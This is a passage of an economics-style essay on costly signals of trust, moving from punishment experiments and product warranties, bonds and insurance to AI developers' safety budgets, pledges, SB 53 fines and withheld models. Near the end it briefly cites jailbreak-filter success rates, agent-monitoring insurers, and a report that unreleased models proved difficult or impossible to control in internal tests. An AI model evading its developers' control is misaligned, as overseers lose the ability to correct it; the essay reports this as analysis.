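When punishing was the only signal, punishers were more trustworthy, though the difference was a third as large as for helpers. When people could also help, punishers returned no more than anyone else. If the same people tend to help and to punish, that overlap could explain part of the drop, but it would not explain why fewer people chose to punish. The decline in punishing fits the prediction that people punish less when they have a better way to show they are trustworthy.

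Receivers might instead have sent punishers more money out of fear. Jordan and colleagues argue against this because signallers could not retaliate in the second stage. They also ran an experiment in which some receivers played a different second stage, where a signaller could reject a low offer at their own expense. Receivers who expected punishers to retaliate would then have had a good reason to offer them more. In that game, receivers offered punishers only 3 points more, compared with 16 points more in the trust game.

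The experiments support the claim that punishing carries information, but they don't test why it does, because Jordan and colleagues did not make punishing cheaper for some participants than for others. They relied instead on habits that people had formed in daily life, and they consider this a strength because it suggests that the signal works outside the laboratory. But it also leaves open the simpler explanation that someone who dislikes selfishness may both punish it and avoid acting selfishly, even if punishing costs them as much as it costs everyone else.

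Later studies agree that punishment can signal trustworthiness, but most suggest it is a poor signal. In *Third-party punishers do not compete to be chosen as partners*, people spent more on both punishing and helping when someone would observe them, but the effect was stronger for helping, and observers had a clearer preference for helpers. In *Why we don't always punish*, people chose between onlookers who had responded to unfairness in different ways, and 82% preferred one who had compensated the victim. Punishing still looked better when an onlooker did it than when it came from the victim, whose motive might be revenge.

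*Acting without considering personal costs signals trustworthiness in helpers but not punishers* (2024) also suggests that motive matters. Helpers seemed more trustworthy when they acted without checking the personal cost, but punishers did not. One reason may be that people who rush to help have few obvious motives besides kindness, while those who rush to punish may be angry or want to seem formidable.

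*Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation* reports that cooperation fell in experiments where onlookers earned money by punishing, even though most people expected the payment to increase cooperation. The decline began before anyone had been punished, and only a rule restricting punishment to unfair offers prevented it. When punishing is profitable, people who don't care about fairness also have a reason to do it, so it should be weaker evidence that someone cares about fairness. Yet the people whom the punishers were supposed to protect disproportionately chose games with paid punishers, giving up nearly 20% of their own expected earnings.

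## Warranties, performance bonds, insurance and accepted liability

In the Budapest experiment, the researchers decided how much each signal would cost high and low types. A firm can create its own cost difference by promising to pay if its product fails. Suppose 1% of a good firm's machines fail and 10% of a bad firm's, and either firm can promise buyers 100 for each machine that fails. The promise costs the good firm an average of 1 per machine and the bad firm 10. If being trusted is worth 5 per machine to either firm, only the good firm gains by making the promise.

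| Promised payment | Expected cost to the good firm | Expected cost to the bad firm | Who gains by promising |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.4 | 4 | Both |
| 100 | 1 | 10 | Good firm only |
| 600 | 6 | 60 | Neither |

Any payment between 50 and 500 separates the two. If trust is worth V and their failure rates are g and b, the payment D must satisfy gD < V < bD.

In *No Pain, No Gain*, a review of research on how firms signal quality, Kirmani and Rao (2000) call such a promise default-contingent because the firm loses money only if its product falls short. Unlike the drinks maker's advertising, a warranty can persuade someone who will never buy from the firm again, so it suits products people rarely buy, such as cars.

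But a warranty, like advertising, fails as a signal if bad products are much cheaper to make. A bad firm whose machines cost 15 less to make can pay the extra 9 in claims and still undercut the good firm.

### Warranties that make trust unnecessary

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, argued that even a seller with no competitors is not free to mislead buyers it will never meet again. Suppose a machine is worth 1,000 to a buyer if it works and nothing if it breaks. With a warranty that pays 1,000 if it breaks, she gets 1,000 in value either way, so she will pay up to 1,000 without knowing how often such machines break.

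Suppose the seller offers the machine for 900 with no warranty. A seller whose machines break with probability f would earn 1,000 × (1 − f) with the full warranty, so it gains by switching only if f is above 10%. But a machine that breaks more than 10% of the time is worth less than 900 to the buyer, so she should refuse it. The same reasoning applies to any offer with less than full cover. Every seller therefore gives the full warranty.

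In Grossman's equilibrium, good and bad sellers offer the same warranty, so the buyer never finds out which kind she is dealing with. She doesn't need to, because the seller covers her whole loss. The warranty is therefore not a signal in Spence's sense. In Spence's 1977 model, better firms offer larger warranties and buyers infer quality from the difference. Grossman's result is useful for machines, but it doesn't extend to harms that money cannot repair.

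Grossman assumed that buyers cannot affect whether a machine breaks and that anyone can easily check whether it has. He was surprised that sellers don't offer warranties more often. He noted that people can buy health insurance, but not usually from their doctors, and theft insurance, but not from the firm that sells them a burglar alarm.

One reason may be moral hazard, the tendency of people to take less care when someone else will pay for the damage. Kirmani and Rao mention customers who copy software and then return it, claiming it doesn't work. *Warranties as Signals under Consumer Moral Hazard* (Lutz, 1989) showed that when buyers choose how well to maintain a product, its maker may signal high quality with a low warranty and a low price. For example, suppose buyers neglect a machine if the warranty pays 100 but look after it if the warranty pays only 50, and good machines respond better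 to maintenance.

| | Good machine | Bad machine |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate with a warranty of 100 | 20% | 25% |
| Failure rate with a warranty of 50 | 1% | 20% |
| Expected payout with a warranty of 100 | 20 | 25 |
| Expected payout with a warranty of 50 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Saving from the smaller warranty | 19.5 | 15 |

If a maker has to cut its price by 17 when it offers the smaller warranty, only the maker of the good machine gains by offering it. A buyer who assumed that a larger warranty meant better quality would then choose the worse machine.

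### Whether longer warranties indicate better products

*A Consumer-Side Experimental Examination of Signaling Theory* (Boulding and Kirmani, 1993) tested how people interpret warranties. The experiment varied a warranty's length, its scope and the conditions that should make it believable, and people's judgements of quality broadly fitted signalling theory. A better warranty raised people's opinion of the product when the firm had a good reputation and lowered it when the firm had a poor one. This is a reasonable response if a disreputable firm is unlikely to pay, since the promise then costs the firm little.

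The evidence is mixed on whether people are right to trust long warranties. Kirmani and Rao cite studies by Wiener (1985) and Kelley (1988) that linked warranties to the reliability of durable goods. Priest found no such link in 1981, and neither did Gerner and Bryant. In 1996 Agrawal, Richardson and Grimm compared warranties with reliability ratings in the magazine *Consumer Reports* and found only a weak positive relationship.

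Data on American cars suggest one reason why the relationship between warranty length and reliability might be weak. *Warranty Length, Product Reliability, and Secondary Markets* finds a U-shaped relationship, in which the most and least reliable manufacturers offer longer warranties than those in between. The paper attributes this to manufacturers' ability to buy back their used cars. A maker of unreliable cars can use buybacks to avoid much of the expense of a long warranty, while a maker of very reliable cars has few claims to pay anyway.

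*Warranty Signalling and Reputation* models a newcomer competing with an established product whose reliability buyers already know. In this model, the less reliable product may carry the longer warranty, so a comparison across firms could find longer warranties on worse products even though firms are using warranties as signals.

Buyers respond to warranties. *Consumers' perception of a warranty as a signal of quality* (Choi, 2006) reports that Hyundai extended its engine and transmission warranty in 1999 from 5 years or 60,000 miles to 10 years or 100,000 miles, and that its share of the American market then rose from 1.1% to 4%. Volkswagen made the opposite change in 2002, and its American sales fell by 30% over three years. Sales and market shares change for many reasons, so these cases prove little by themselves.

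Choi also analysed the choices of 1,173 households that bought new cars, to test whether buyers wanted long warranties as evidence of quality or just as insurance. If they wanted insurance, people who spend more of their income on car insurance should value warranties more, and if they wanted evidence, warranties should matter more for models that *Consumer Reports* had not rated. Choi found support for the evidence motive and only weak support for the insurance motive. But spending on car insurance is a rough measure of how much someone dislikes risk, since it also depends on the car and the driver.

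Guajardo, Cohen and Netessine (2016) estimated that the median American buyer would pay about $850 for an extra year of warranty, or 3.1% of the median car's price. That sum includes the value of free repairs as well as anything buyers infer about the car's quality. These studies are stronger evidence that buyers value warranties than that a long warranty indicates a good car.

### Bonds, disputed claims and reputations

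A warranty is worth little if the firm might disappear or refuse to pay. Kirmani and Rao give the example of a fly-by-night firm in a country where customers have no legal recourse. A performance bond removes this worry. Before starting work, the firm deposits money with a third party or pays for a guarantor's backing, and the third party or guarantor pays the customer if the firm fails to deliver.

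A deposit also ties up capital, which costs some firms more than others, whatever their quality. Suppose that setting aside 100 for a year costs a small, careful firm 10 in interest and a large, careless one 2. If their failure rates are 1% and 10%, the bond's total expected cost is 11 for the careful firm and 12 for the careless one. The bond then separates them only if trust is worth between 11 and 12, because the large firm's lower interest cost nearly offsets the small firm's lower expected loss from failure.

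Someone also has to decide whether the firm has failed. Kirmani and Rao point out that a 1,000-hour warranty on a light bulb is a poor signal because nobody counts the hours. Payouts when nothing has failed are just as damaging. In the first example, the payment was 100. If customers fail to prove one real failure in five, and 5% of sound machines lead to a payout anyway, the good firm's expected cost rises from 1 to 5.75 and the bad firm's from 10 to 12.5. If trust is worth 5, the good firm no longer gains by making the promise, and the range of payments that separates the two firms shrinks from 50–500 to about 40–87.

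A reputation can serve as a bond without anyone having to deposit money. Klein and Leffler (1981) gave the standard account in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*. As Rasmusen (1989) summarises it in *Product Quality with Information Dissemination and Switching Costs*, sellers keep quality high because they expect future profits from prices that stay above the cost of production.

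For example, suppose a firm sells a customer one machine a year, and a good machine costs 10 to make while a bad one that looks identical costs 7. The firm can gain 3 by selling a bad machine, but the customer will then leave for good. If the price is 10, an honest firm makes no profit, so it loses nothing when the customer leaves. If the price is 10.50, it makes 0.50 a year, and at 10% interest a permanent income of 0.50 a year is worth 5, which is more than the firm would gain by cheating. Any price above 10.30 is enough to make cheating unprofitable.

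The high price works as a commitment because it gives any firm in that position a reason to behave well. The commitment weakens if the firm expects its business to end. If it has only five more years of sales, its future profits are worth about 1.90, and cheating is more profitable than behaving well. An AI developer similarly has less reason to protect its reputation if it expects to sell itself, or to gain a lead so large that customers will have no alternative.

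### Insurance and the insurer's judgement

With a warranty or a bond, the firm backs its claim with its own money. If it buys insurance instead, the insurer bears the loss, and the premium is the evidence. An insurer that can tell the good firm from the bad one would charge the good firm about 1 and the bad firm about 10 for cover of 100, plus its expenses. A customer who sees the premium can then rely on the judgement of an insurer that inspected the firm and will lose money if the inspection was careless.

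If the insurer cannot tell good firms from bad ones, and half its clients are bad, it has to charge everyone at least 5.5. Insurance then costs both firms the same, so a customer learns nothing from seeing that a firm has it. The good firm may even go without, since the cover is worth only 1 to it. This is why Grossman thought it important that sellers provide the cover themselves. An outside insurer would do just as well if it knew each seller's quality and priced accordingly, but he thought this was rare.

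Insurance can also make firms less careful. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, considered a law requiring firms to insure against all the harm they might do. If insurers can observe a firm's care and set the premium to match, the firm takes the right amount of care, because each precaution lowers its premium by as much as it lowers the expected harm to others. If insurers cannot observe care, the firm takes none, because its premium stays the same whatever it does. An uninsured firm would at least have some reason to take care, because its own assets would be at risk.

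Shavell expected insurers to be better at checking equipment than behaviour. They can easily verify that a power company has installed a safety device, but not how well it trains its operators. Likewise, an insurer could confirm that an AI developer has bought software to monitor its models, but would find it harder to tell whether staff act on the warnings.

### Losses larger than the firm

Shavell's main subject was a limit on every promise to pay. Someone with $30,000 who causes $100,000 of damage loses only $30,000, so they have no more reason to prevent that accident than one that does $30,000 of damage. Lawyers call such a person judgment-proof. Full insurance is also a bad bargain for them, because 70% of the premium pays for losses that someone else would otherwise bear.

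Suppose a precaution costs a firm $3 million and reduces the chance of a $100 million accident from 10% to 5%. It prevents $5 million of expected harm, so it is worth taking. But under strict liability, which makes a firm pay for any accident it causes, a firm with $40 million of assets would save only $2 million in expected payments, so it would not take the precaution. Only firms with more than $60 million of assets would.

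Under a negligence rule, a firm pays only if it failed to take proper care. Taking the precaution then frees the $40 million firm from its whole expected liability of $4 million, so the precaution is worth its $3 million cost after all. Any firm with more than $30 million would take it. Shavell proved more generally that the problem is less severe under negligence, although courts have to be able to recognise proper care.

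For an AI catastrophe, the limit could make a promise to pay almost worthless as a signal. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 0.1% with a careless developer and 0.01% with a careful one, and each can lose at most $500 billion. Their expected losses are $0.5 billion and $0.05 billion, the same ten-to-one ratio as for the two machine makers. But if being trusted is worth $5 billion, the careless developer will make the same promise as the careful one. To deter it, the maximum loss would have to exceed $5 trillion.

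An entry fee could in theory make up the difference, as in Martin's model of international institutions. After expected losses, trust is worth $4.5 billion to the careless developer and $4.95 billion to the careful one, so a fee between those figures would keep out only the careless one. But the careful developer would keep less than a tenth of what trust was worth to it, and whoever set the fee would need to know the value of trust and both probabilities very accurately.

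Penalties for smaller failures are more promising. Suppose a less serious accident, caused by the same kind of carelessness, has a 10% chance of happening at the careless developer and a 1% chance at the careful one. A $100 billion penalty then has an expected cost of $10 billion for the careless developer and $1 billion for the careful one, a difference large enough to tell them apart. In 2024, the law professor Gabriel Weil made a similar proposal that courts in cases of limited harm add damages for the uninsurable catastrophe that the same conduct risked. Such penalties only work if small accidents are a good guide to the risk of large ones, and they give developers a strong reason to hide small accidents.

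Shavell reviewed several other remedies, most of which would work less well for a catastrophe on this scale. The law could require a firm to own enough to pay for the harm it might do, but no developer could meet that requirement here. Even in ordinary cases, the requirement would exclude firms that could afford the expected harm but not the worst case, such as a chemical plant that might do $2 million of damage but does $100,000 on average. Compulsory insurance would make an insurer pay, but the insurer cannot pay more than it owns either. Extending liability to parent companies or shareholders adds their assets, and the threat of prison gives managers something to lose besides money. The law can also require particular precautions, if regulators know which ones to require.

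All the financial remedies also depend on a working legal system after the event, so nobody would collect if a catastrophe destroyed the courts or the currency.

### Indemnities and insurance for AI

In September 2023 Microsoft promised to defend commercial customers sued for copyright infringement over the output of its Copilot assistants, and to pay any resulting damages, provided the customers had used its built-in content filters. Google and OpenAI made similar promises that autumn. The filter condition addresses the problem Lutz studied, since a customer who could deliberately copy protected work at Microsoft's expense would have little reason to be careful.

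These indemnities are more like Grossman's full warranty than a signal. When all the large vendors offer much the same protection, customers cannot use it to rank them, but those with good cover also have less need to. The promises are also narrow, so a vendor that expects to win its copyright cases, or can easily afford to lose them, may make them and still be careless about dangerous capabilities.

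Insurers, by contrast, have been moving to exclude AI risks. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) reported in July that they were preparing to do so. By November, according to *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026), exclusions were spreading through American businesses' general and professional liability policies, and most brokers' clients had not checked whether they were still covered.

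Many other policies don't mention AI. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that this silence could lead to disputes over claims and that the market has no clear standard yet. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects disputes over the new explicit exclusions too. Such disputes weaken insurance as evidence of care, just as errors in paying claims weakened the machine makers' warranties.

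An exclusion that applies to every client suggests that insurers cannot yet price the risk, but it gives no information about how careful any one client is. Insurers may be unable to tell careful users of AI from careless ones, or they may worry that a fault in one widely used model could cause thousands of claims at once, even if all their clients were careful.

Some companies are trying to supply the missing information. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which launched in 2025, combines insurance for AI agents with audits against its own standard, AIUC-1. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading. Harbor just raised $10 million* (2026) describes Harbor, a San Francisco start-up that wants to monitor every AI agent a client runs, block harmful actions, and cover the remaining risk with its own money. Continuous monitoring would address Shavell's worry that insurers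 can inspect equipment but not behaviour. But a start-up that has just raised $10 million can't pay for much harm unless larger insurers back it.

The market for such policies is still small. In *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026), Erin Kenneally says that most companies have not bought AI-specific insurance and that insurers are removing AI from policies faster than they are adding it. Her company aims to provide insurers with evidence for pricing AI risks, so she has an interest in drawing attention to the gap. The article also reports that standard cybersecurity controls didn't help in 92% of AI incidents. If that is right, insurers cannot judge whether a client is careful with AI just by reusing their computer security checklists.

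Most of this activity concerns businesses that use AI. Even if insurers learn to price a company's use of a customer-service agent, the premium will be little evidence of whether the developer of the underlying model would hold back a dangerous successor.

### Liability that a firm chooses and liability that the law imposes

A promise to pay can distinguish firms only if they are free not to make it. Suppose a law makes every manufacturer pay 100 for each failure. The good and bad firms then pay 1 and 10 per machine whatever they say about themselves, so a claim to be reliable is cheap talk again.

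Imposed liability can still improve conduct. If the bad firm could reduce its failure rate from 10% to 1% by spending 5 per machine, it would save 9 per machine in payments. A government that mainly wants developers to be careful might prefer imposed liability to any signal, because it would not need to work out which developers were already careful.

Imposed liability can also sort firms indirectly. If selling a machine brings in a profit of 6 before any payments for failures, and the bad firm cannot improve, liability will drive it out of business while the good firm stays. Buyers can then treat a firm's survival as evidence that it is good. If the law requires every firm to buy insurance, premiums can still differ, so those set by an insurer that can judge its clients would provide evidence about them.

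Weil proposes making AI developers strictly liable for certain harms and requiring them to carry insurance. A 2024 European Union directive extends no-fault liability for defective products to software, including AI. Since these rules would apply to careful and careless developers alike, a developer's compliance would not be evidence of unusual care.

A developer that wants to distinguish itself has to accept more liability than the law requires. It might agree to pay for certain harms without proof of negligence, give up contract terms that limit its liability, or have a richer parent company guarantee its debts. Only the additional exposure counts as a signal. For a large enough catastrophe, there may be no additional exposure, because the developer would already lose everything it owns under ordinary liability.

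A developer's refusal to accept liability is weaker evidence against it than in Grossman's model. A careful developer might refuse because its users can cause failures, because courts might blame it for harm it did not cause, or because it is too small to survive one unlucky accident. A fine for false safety statements avoids some of these problems, because a developer risks the fine only if it makes a safety statement.

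## Safety spending, pledges and withheld models at AI companies

A fine for false safety statements costs an honest developer nothing, but most of the evidence of care that AI companies offer is costly even for those that are as careful as they claim. In *Decoding Intentions* (2023), the Georgetown University research centre CSET applied four kinds of costly signal to AI. Two of them, sunk costs and tied hands, come from Fearon, and the political scientist Kai Quek added the other two.

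| | The developer pays whatever it does later | The final cost depends on what the developer does later |
|---|---|---|
| It pays now | Sunk costs, such as building a testing facility | Reducible costs, such as designing models that are easier to interpret |
| It pays later | Instalment costs, such as years of accounting for the chips in its data centres | Tied hands, such as a public promise to test its models |

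CSET defines a costly signal as one whose sender loses something if it breaks its word. Only the signals in the right-hand column fit this definition. Those in the left-hand column can only show what kind of developer is sending them, and only if a careless developer would lose more or gain less from the same act.

CSET's two main company examples date from early 2023. OpenAI released its GPT-4 model with a system card, a report on a model's risks and on how the developer tested it. The card took time to produce, and admitting to the model's faults put OpenAI's reputation at risk. Anthropic had trained a version of its Claude model in 2022, but it waited until another company had released a similarly capable product, giving up the revenue it could have earned by going first. CSET classed this lost revenue as an instalment cost. It considered the delay the more successful signal, because the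 rush that followed OpenAI's release of ChatGPT had overshadowed the system card. (One of the report's authors, Helen Toner, sat on OpenAI's board at the time.)

An honest system card would embarrass a careless developer more than a careful one, since the careless developer would have more faults to report. But it can leave out the worst faults or never look for them. Delaying a release is harder to fake, but the lost sales would hurt a careless developer with the same model just as much. A delay therefore distinguishes careful developers from careless ones only if the careful ones mind the lost sales less, perhaps because they also want to avoid starting a race.

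The delay also did not commit Anthropic to anything. The Effective Altruism Forum post *What could be more topical on the EAF* claims that Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that the company would release only "second-best" models. Anthropic later released Claude 3 Opus and other models that it described as frontier models.

### Safety budgets

A rich developer can afford the same safety spending more easily than a poor one. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) analyses the prospectus that Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public, and reports that the company had $131 billion on hand. A $1 billion safety programme would use less than 1% of that. A careful start-up with $200 million could not match it, so a large safety budget may show only that a developer is rich.

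Safety research may still have a lower net cost for a developer that wants the results anyway. Suppose two developers each consider two programmes, each costing $1 billion, and being trusted is worth $500 million to either developer. The table shows the value of the results to each developer and the programme's cost minus that value, in millions of dollars.

| Programme | Value to careful developer | Value to careless developer | Net cost to careful developer | Net cost to careless developer | Who runs it |
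|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making models follow instructions | 900 | 800 | 100 | 200 | Both |
| Testing for catastrophic misuse | 700 | 100 | 300 | 900 | Careful only |

The first programme is poor evidence of care because a model that follows instructions is also a better product. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) makes this point about research on getting models to follow their specifications. The value of that research as a signal depends on how much developers would have spent on it anyway, and they already have good reasons to spend a lot. The second programme distinguishes the two developers because only the careful one wants to know the answer.

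The example assumes that trust is worth the same to both developers. But if a government leaves trusted developers alone, trust may be worth more to the careless one, which would otherwise have to change more of what it does. The careless developer would run both programmes if trust were worth $1 billion to it. In the drinks maker's case, by contrast, the better firm gained more from being believed.

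Outsiders would therefore need to know what a safety budget buys, but developers publish much more about their safety work than about what they spend on it. There is also no agreed definition of safety spending. An engineer may train a model to refuse dangerous requests and to be more helpful in the same afternoon, and the company can decide which budget to charge. California's new law on frontier AI, discussed below, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks but not budgets.

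Particular sacrifices are easier to interpret. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports from the prospectus that Anthropic postponed pre-training, the first and longest stage of building a model, to better protect the model's weights from theft. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them can run the model. The delay is good evidence that Anthropic takes theft seriously, because a month is a long time in a fast-moving industry. It is weaker evidence that Anthropic would hold back a dangerous model of its own, because stolen weights would also help its competitors, and a developer that cared only about profit might have accepted the same delay.

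Results can be better evidence of trustworthiness than spending. *Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026) describes Anthropic's tests of filters against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its safety rules. The filters reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but they used meaningfully more computing power and led to some extra refusals of harmless requests. A careless developer could spend as much on computing and have worse filters, but outsiders who can use the model can test the filters by trying to jailbreak it.

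OpenAI made the best-known promise about a safety budget in July 2023. Over four years, it pledged to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to a new Superalignment team, which would work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. In principle this was a better signal than money. Chips that run safety experiments cannot also train the next model, so giving them up should hurt a developer more if it is in a hurry.

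The promise covered only the computing power OpenAI already had, so if the company's total grew tenfold, the pledged 20% would be 2% of the new total. OpenAI also gave up nothing by making the promise. In May 2024 the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left OpenAI, and the company dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received the promised share and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests. The EA Crux Project's *Lab Behavior & Industry* counts more than 25 senior departures from OpenAI that year. OpenAI had published neither its total computing power nor the team's share of it, so outsiders learned of the problem only when people left.

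### Promises to the White House

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous capabilities, protecting model weights, and reporting publicly on what the models could and could not do. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked how well the companies had kept their commitments.

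They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. For example, the promise to research risks to society became four indicators, including whether the company advances AI safety research and whether it takes steps to protect children. For each of the 480 pairs of company and indicator, they searched for documents the company had published by the end of 2024. A company scored 1 if the documents showed that it had done what the indicator required, and 0 otherwise. They did not count leaks, press reports or outside analysis.

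| | Score |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, the highest scorer | 83% |
| Average of the 16 companies | 53% |
| Apple, the lowest scorer | 13% |
| Average for protecting model weights | 17% |

Eleven companies scored zero for protecting weights. The six highest scorers, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, each scored at least 60%. They were also the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

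The scores measure how much public evidence there was that the companies had kept their promises, and there was not enough of it for nearly half of the indicators. A score of zero therefore does not prove that a company broke its promise. Only one of the eight commitments was about publishing information, and a company may have good reasons not to describe its defences against theft. Some of the companies rarely develop models, so a promise to protect model weights hardly applied to them. Apple had signed only five months before the end of the period.

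A high score has a similar weakness because, as Wang and colleagues point out, outsiders often cannot tell whether a company changed its conduct or was already doing what it promised. Large developers had commercial reasons to test their models and fund some safety research before the White House asked them to.

Signing was free, and the White House set up no monitoring or penalties. As in Martin's model of an institution without an entry fee, a careless company had as much reason to join as a careful one. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) criticises voluntary approaches more generally for recommending good conduct without considering what would motivate companies to adopt it. Wang and colleagues recommend more precise commitments, better matched to each company's business, with reports that outsiders can verify. A careless company would then find it harder to sign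 without changing anything.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic voluntarily made a more demanding promise in September 2023, when it published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy set out the safeguards that models would need as they became more capable. If the company's models outgrew its safeguards, it would pause the training of more powerful models or delay their release. An older description on Anthropic's website said that when models reached certain capability thresholds, "we will implement additional safeguards", and that the policy would evolve while keeping this fundamental commitment.

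Even then the promise had exceptions. The first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state's reckless development of AI. Under the 2024 version, the company might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed the same threshold without equivalent safeguards.

Version 3.0, published in February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause, as Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* recounts. Anthropic now publishes Frontier Safety Roadmaps, with goals it grades itself against, and Risk Reports every three to six months, with room for external review. Anthropic warns in the new policy that some future safeguards may be difficult or impossible to achieve unless the whole industry acts together. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments no longer made sense when competitors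 were racing ahead. According to Time, Anthropic still makes a narrower promise to delay development if its leaders believe both that it is leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

Patell and Guest describe two problems that fit this history, although they write about governments. The first is the power shift problem, in which a cost that seems large today becomes small compared with what the party could gain later by breaking its word. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic was worth around $4 billion when it made the promise. Three years later, according to The State of AI, bankers were discussing a valuation of up to $2 trillion. At that valuation, the company had about 500 times as much to lose by falling behind. The second is the type shift problem, in which the party's aims change because new people take charge or the same people change their minds.

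In Farrell and Rabin's terms, the promise to pause was not self-committing. Anthropic could rewrite the policy whenever it chose, so it was held to the promise mainly by the criticism it would face. Harsh critics included Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, who said that Anthropic was dropping the "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself, according to the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*. Customers do not seem to have punished the company much. Mowshowitz reports revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 45% in three months. People who buy a coding assistant may never have cared about the promise, and most of the people who did care were not customers.

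Anthropic's defenders can reply that it changed the policy openly, and that a pause would have done little good if a less careful rival had taken the lead. Openness is some evidence of honesty. But Anthropic could have made the same argument about rivals in 2023, and the argument is strongest when the race is close, which is when outsiders most need the promise to hold. A careless developer could also have promised to pause in 2023 and revised the promise in 2026, so the pledge did little to distinguish Anthropic from a careless developer.

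### Fines for false statements

A promise is harder to abandon quietly if the law penalises lying about it. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and to report serious safety incidents. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about these risks, how a developer manages them, and whether it is complying with its framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

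The design resembles Lachmann and colleagues' used-car dealer, who risks little unless he exaggerates. A developer pays nothing to say that it follows its framework, but it risks a fine if that is false.

The problem is that the fine is small. At its third-quarter rate of revenue, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. If the attorney general detects and proves one false statement in four, a $1 million fine deters only lies worth less than $250,000 to the developer. Being first to release a leading model could be worth thousands of times that. However, a developer may fear the investigation and bad publicity more than the fine, and SB 53 makes detection more likely by protecting employees who report certain dangers.

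A developer can also reduce what it risks by promising less. If it writes that it will "consider" a delay, almost nothing it does will make that statement false. Anthropic's website now lists a separate Frontier Compliance Framework alongside the Responsible Scaling Policy. To know what the company risks by breaking a promise, a reader has to check which document contains the promise and how precisely it is worded.

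Supporting such a law is weak evidence too. *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) notes that Anthropic endorsed SB 53 but had opposed SB 1047, a much stronger bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024. A careless developer might endorse a mild law, if only to head off a stricter one.

Consumer law can apply to some of the same statements. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive customers, and California's unfair competition law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each of a million misled customers as a violation, the maximum would be $2.5 billion. But courts can award much less, and a false claim about catastrophic risk may be hard to connect to anything a customer bought.

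Companies that sell shares face another penalty for false claims, because investors can sue over false statements in a prospectus. Anthropic would therefore have risked being sued if it had invented the month's delay to its training. The warnings in the same document are weaker evidence. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company told investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A careless developer's lawyers would recommend the same warning, because investors are more likely to sue over a hidden danger than an overstated one.

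### Models kept from general release

A developer that withholds a finished model seems to give up more than one that makes a promise. OpenAI withheld its text generator GPT-2 in 2019, releasing it in stages over nine months because it feared misuse. Anthropic withheld a model on a much larger scale in April 2026. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* describes how the company published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not intend to release publicly. Anthropic judged the model too good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. It gave access to a few dozen organisations so they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools.

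Nine weeks later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It uses the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which remained restricted, but has extra safeguards. If a request to Fable 5 seems to involve hacking, biology, chemistry or an attempt to copy the model, a less capable model answers instead.

Anthropic gave caution as its reason for the restrictions. Another explanation is that withholding a model is good marketing, since people may assume that a product too dangerous to sell is impressive. Outsiders could not easily check how impressive it was. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest results reported for the later models. But some evidence came from users with their own reputations at stake. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, said it had used Mythos Preview to find and fix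 271 security flaws.

Anthropic may also have lacked the computing power to serve everyone. The Information's headline *Anthropic’s Mythos Is a Security Powerhouse. It’s Also a Budget Buster* suggests that the model was expensive to run. If a company is already using its chips to make money from other models, it may lose almost nothing by withholding an expensive new one. A careless developer in that position would also withhold the model and say it was being cautious.

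The developer also had a commercial reason to withhold its model. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* argues that rivals, mostly Chinese, distil leading models soon after release by training cheaper ones on their outputs. A developer that keeps its best model private protects its lead.

The later restrictions help distinguish these explanations. A company that was only short of chips could have rationed Fable 5 by price or number of requests, whatever the subject. Anthropic instead restricted answers on hacking, biology and chemistry, where misuse is most dangerous, and gave some of the withheld abilities to people who defend computer systems. Caution explains these choices better than scarcity does. Stratechery's commercial explanation accounts for the block on copying at least as well as caution does. In April, however, outsiders could see only that the model was unavailable,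 which would have been true under any of these explanations.

Developers also keep using the models they withhold. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report from November 2026, draws on interviews with more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. These sources said that both companies had models far more powerful than any they had released, that the models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and that many employees no longer believed such models could be released safely. Some employees wanted to keep future models for internal use only, and others wanted to stop training new ones.

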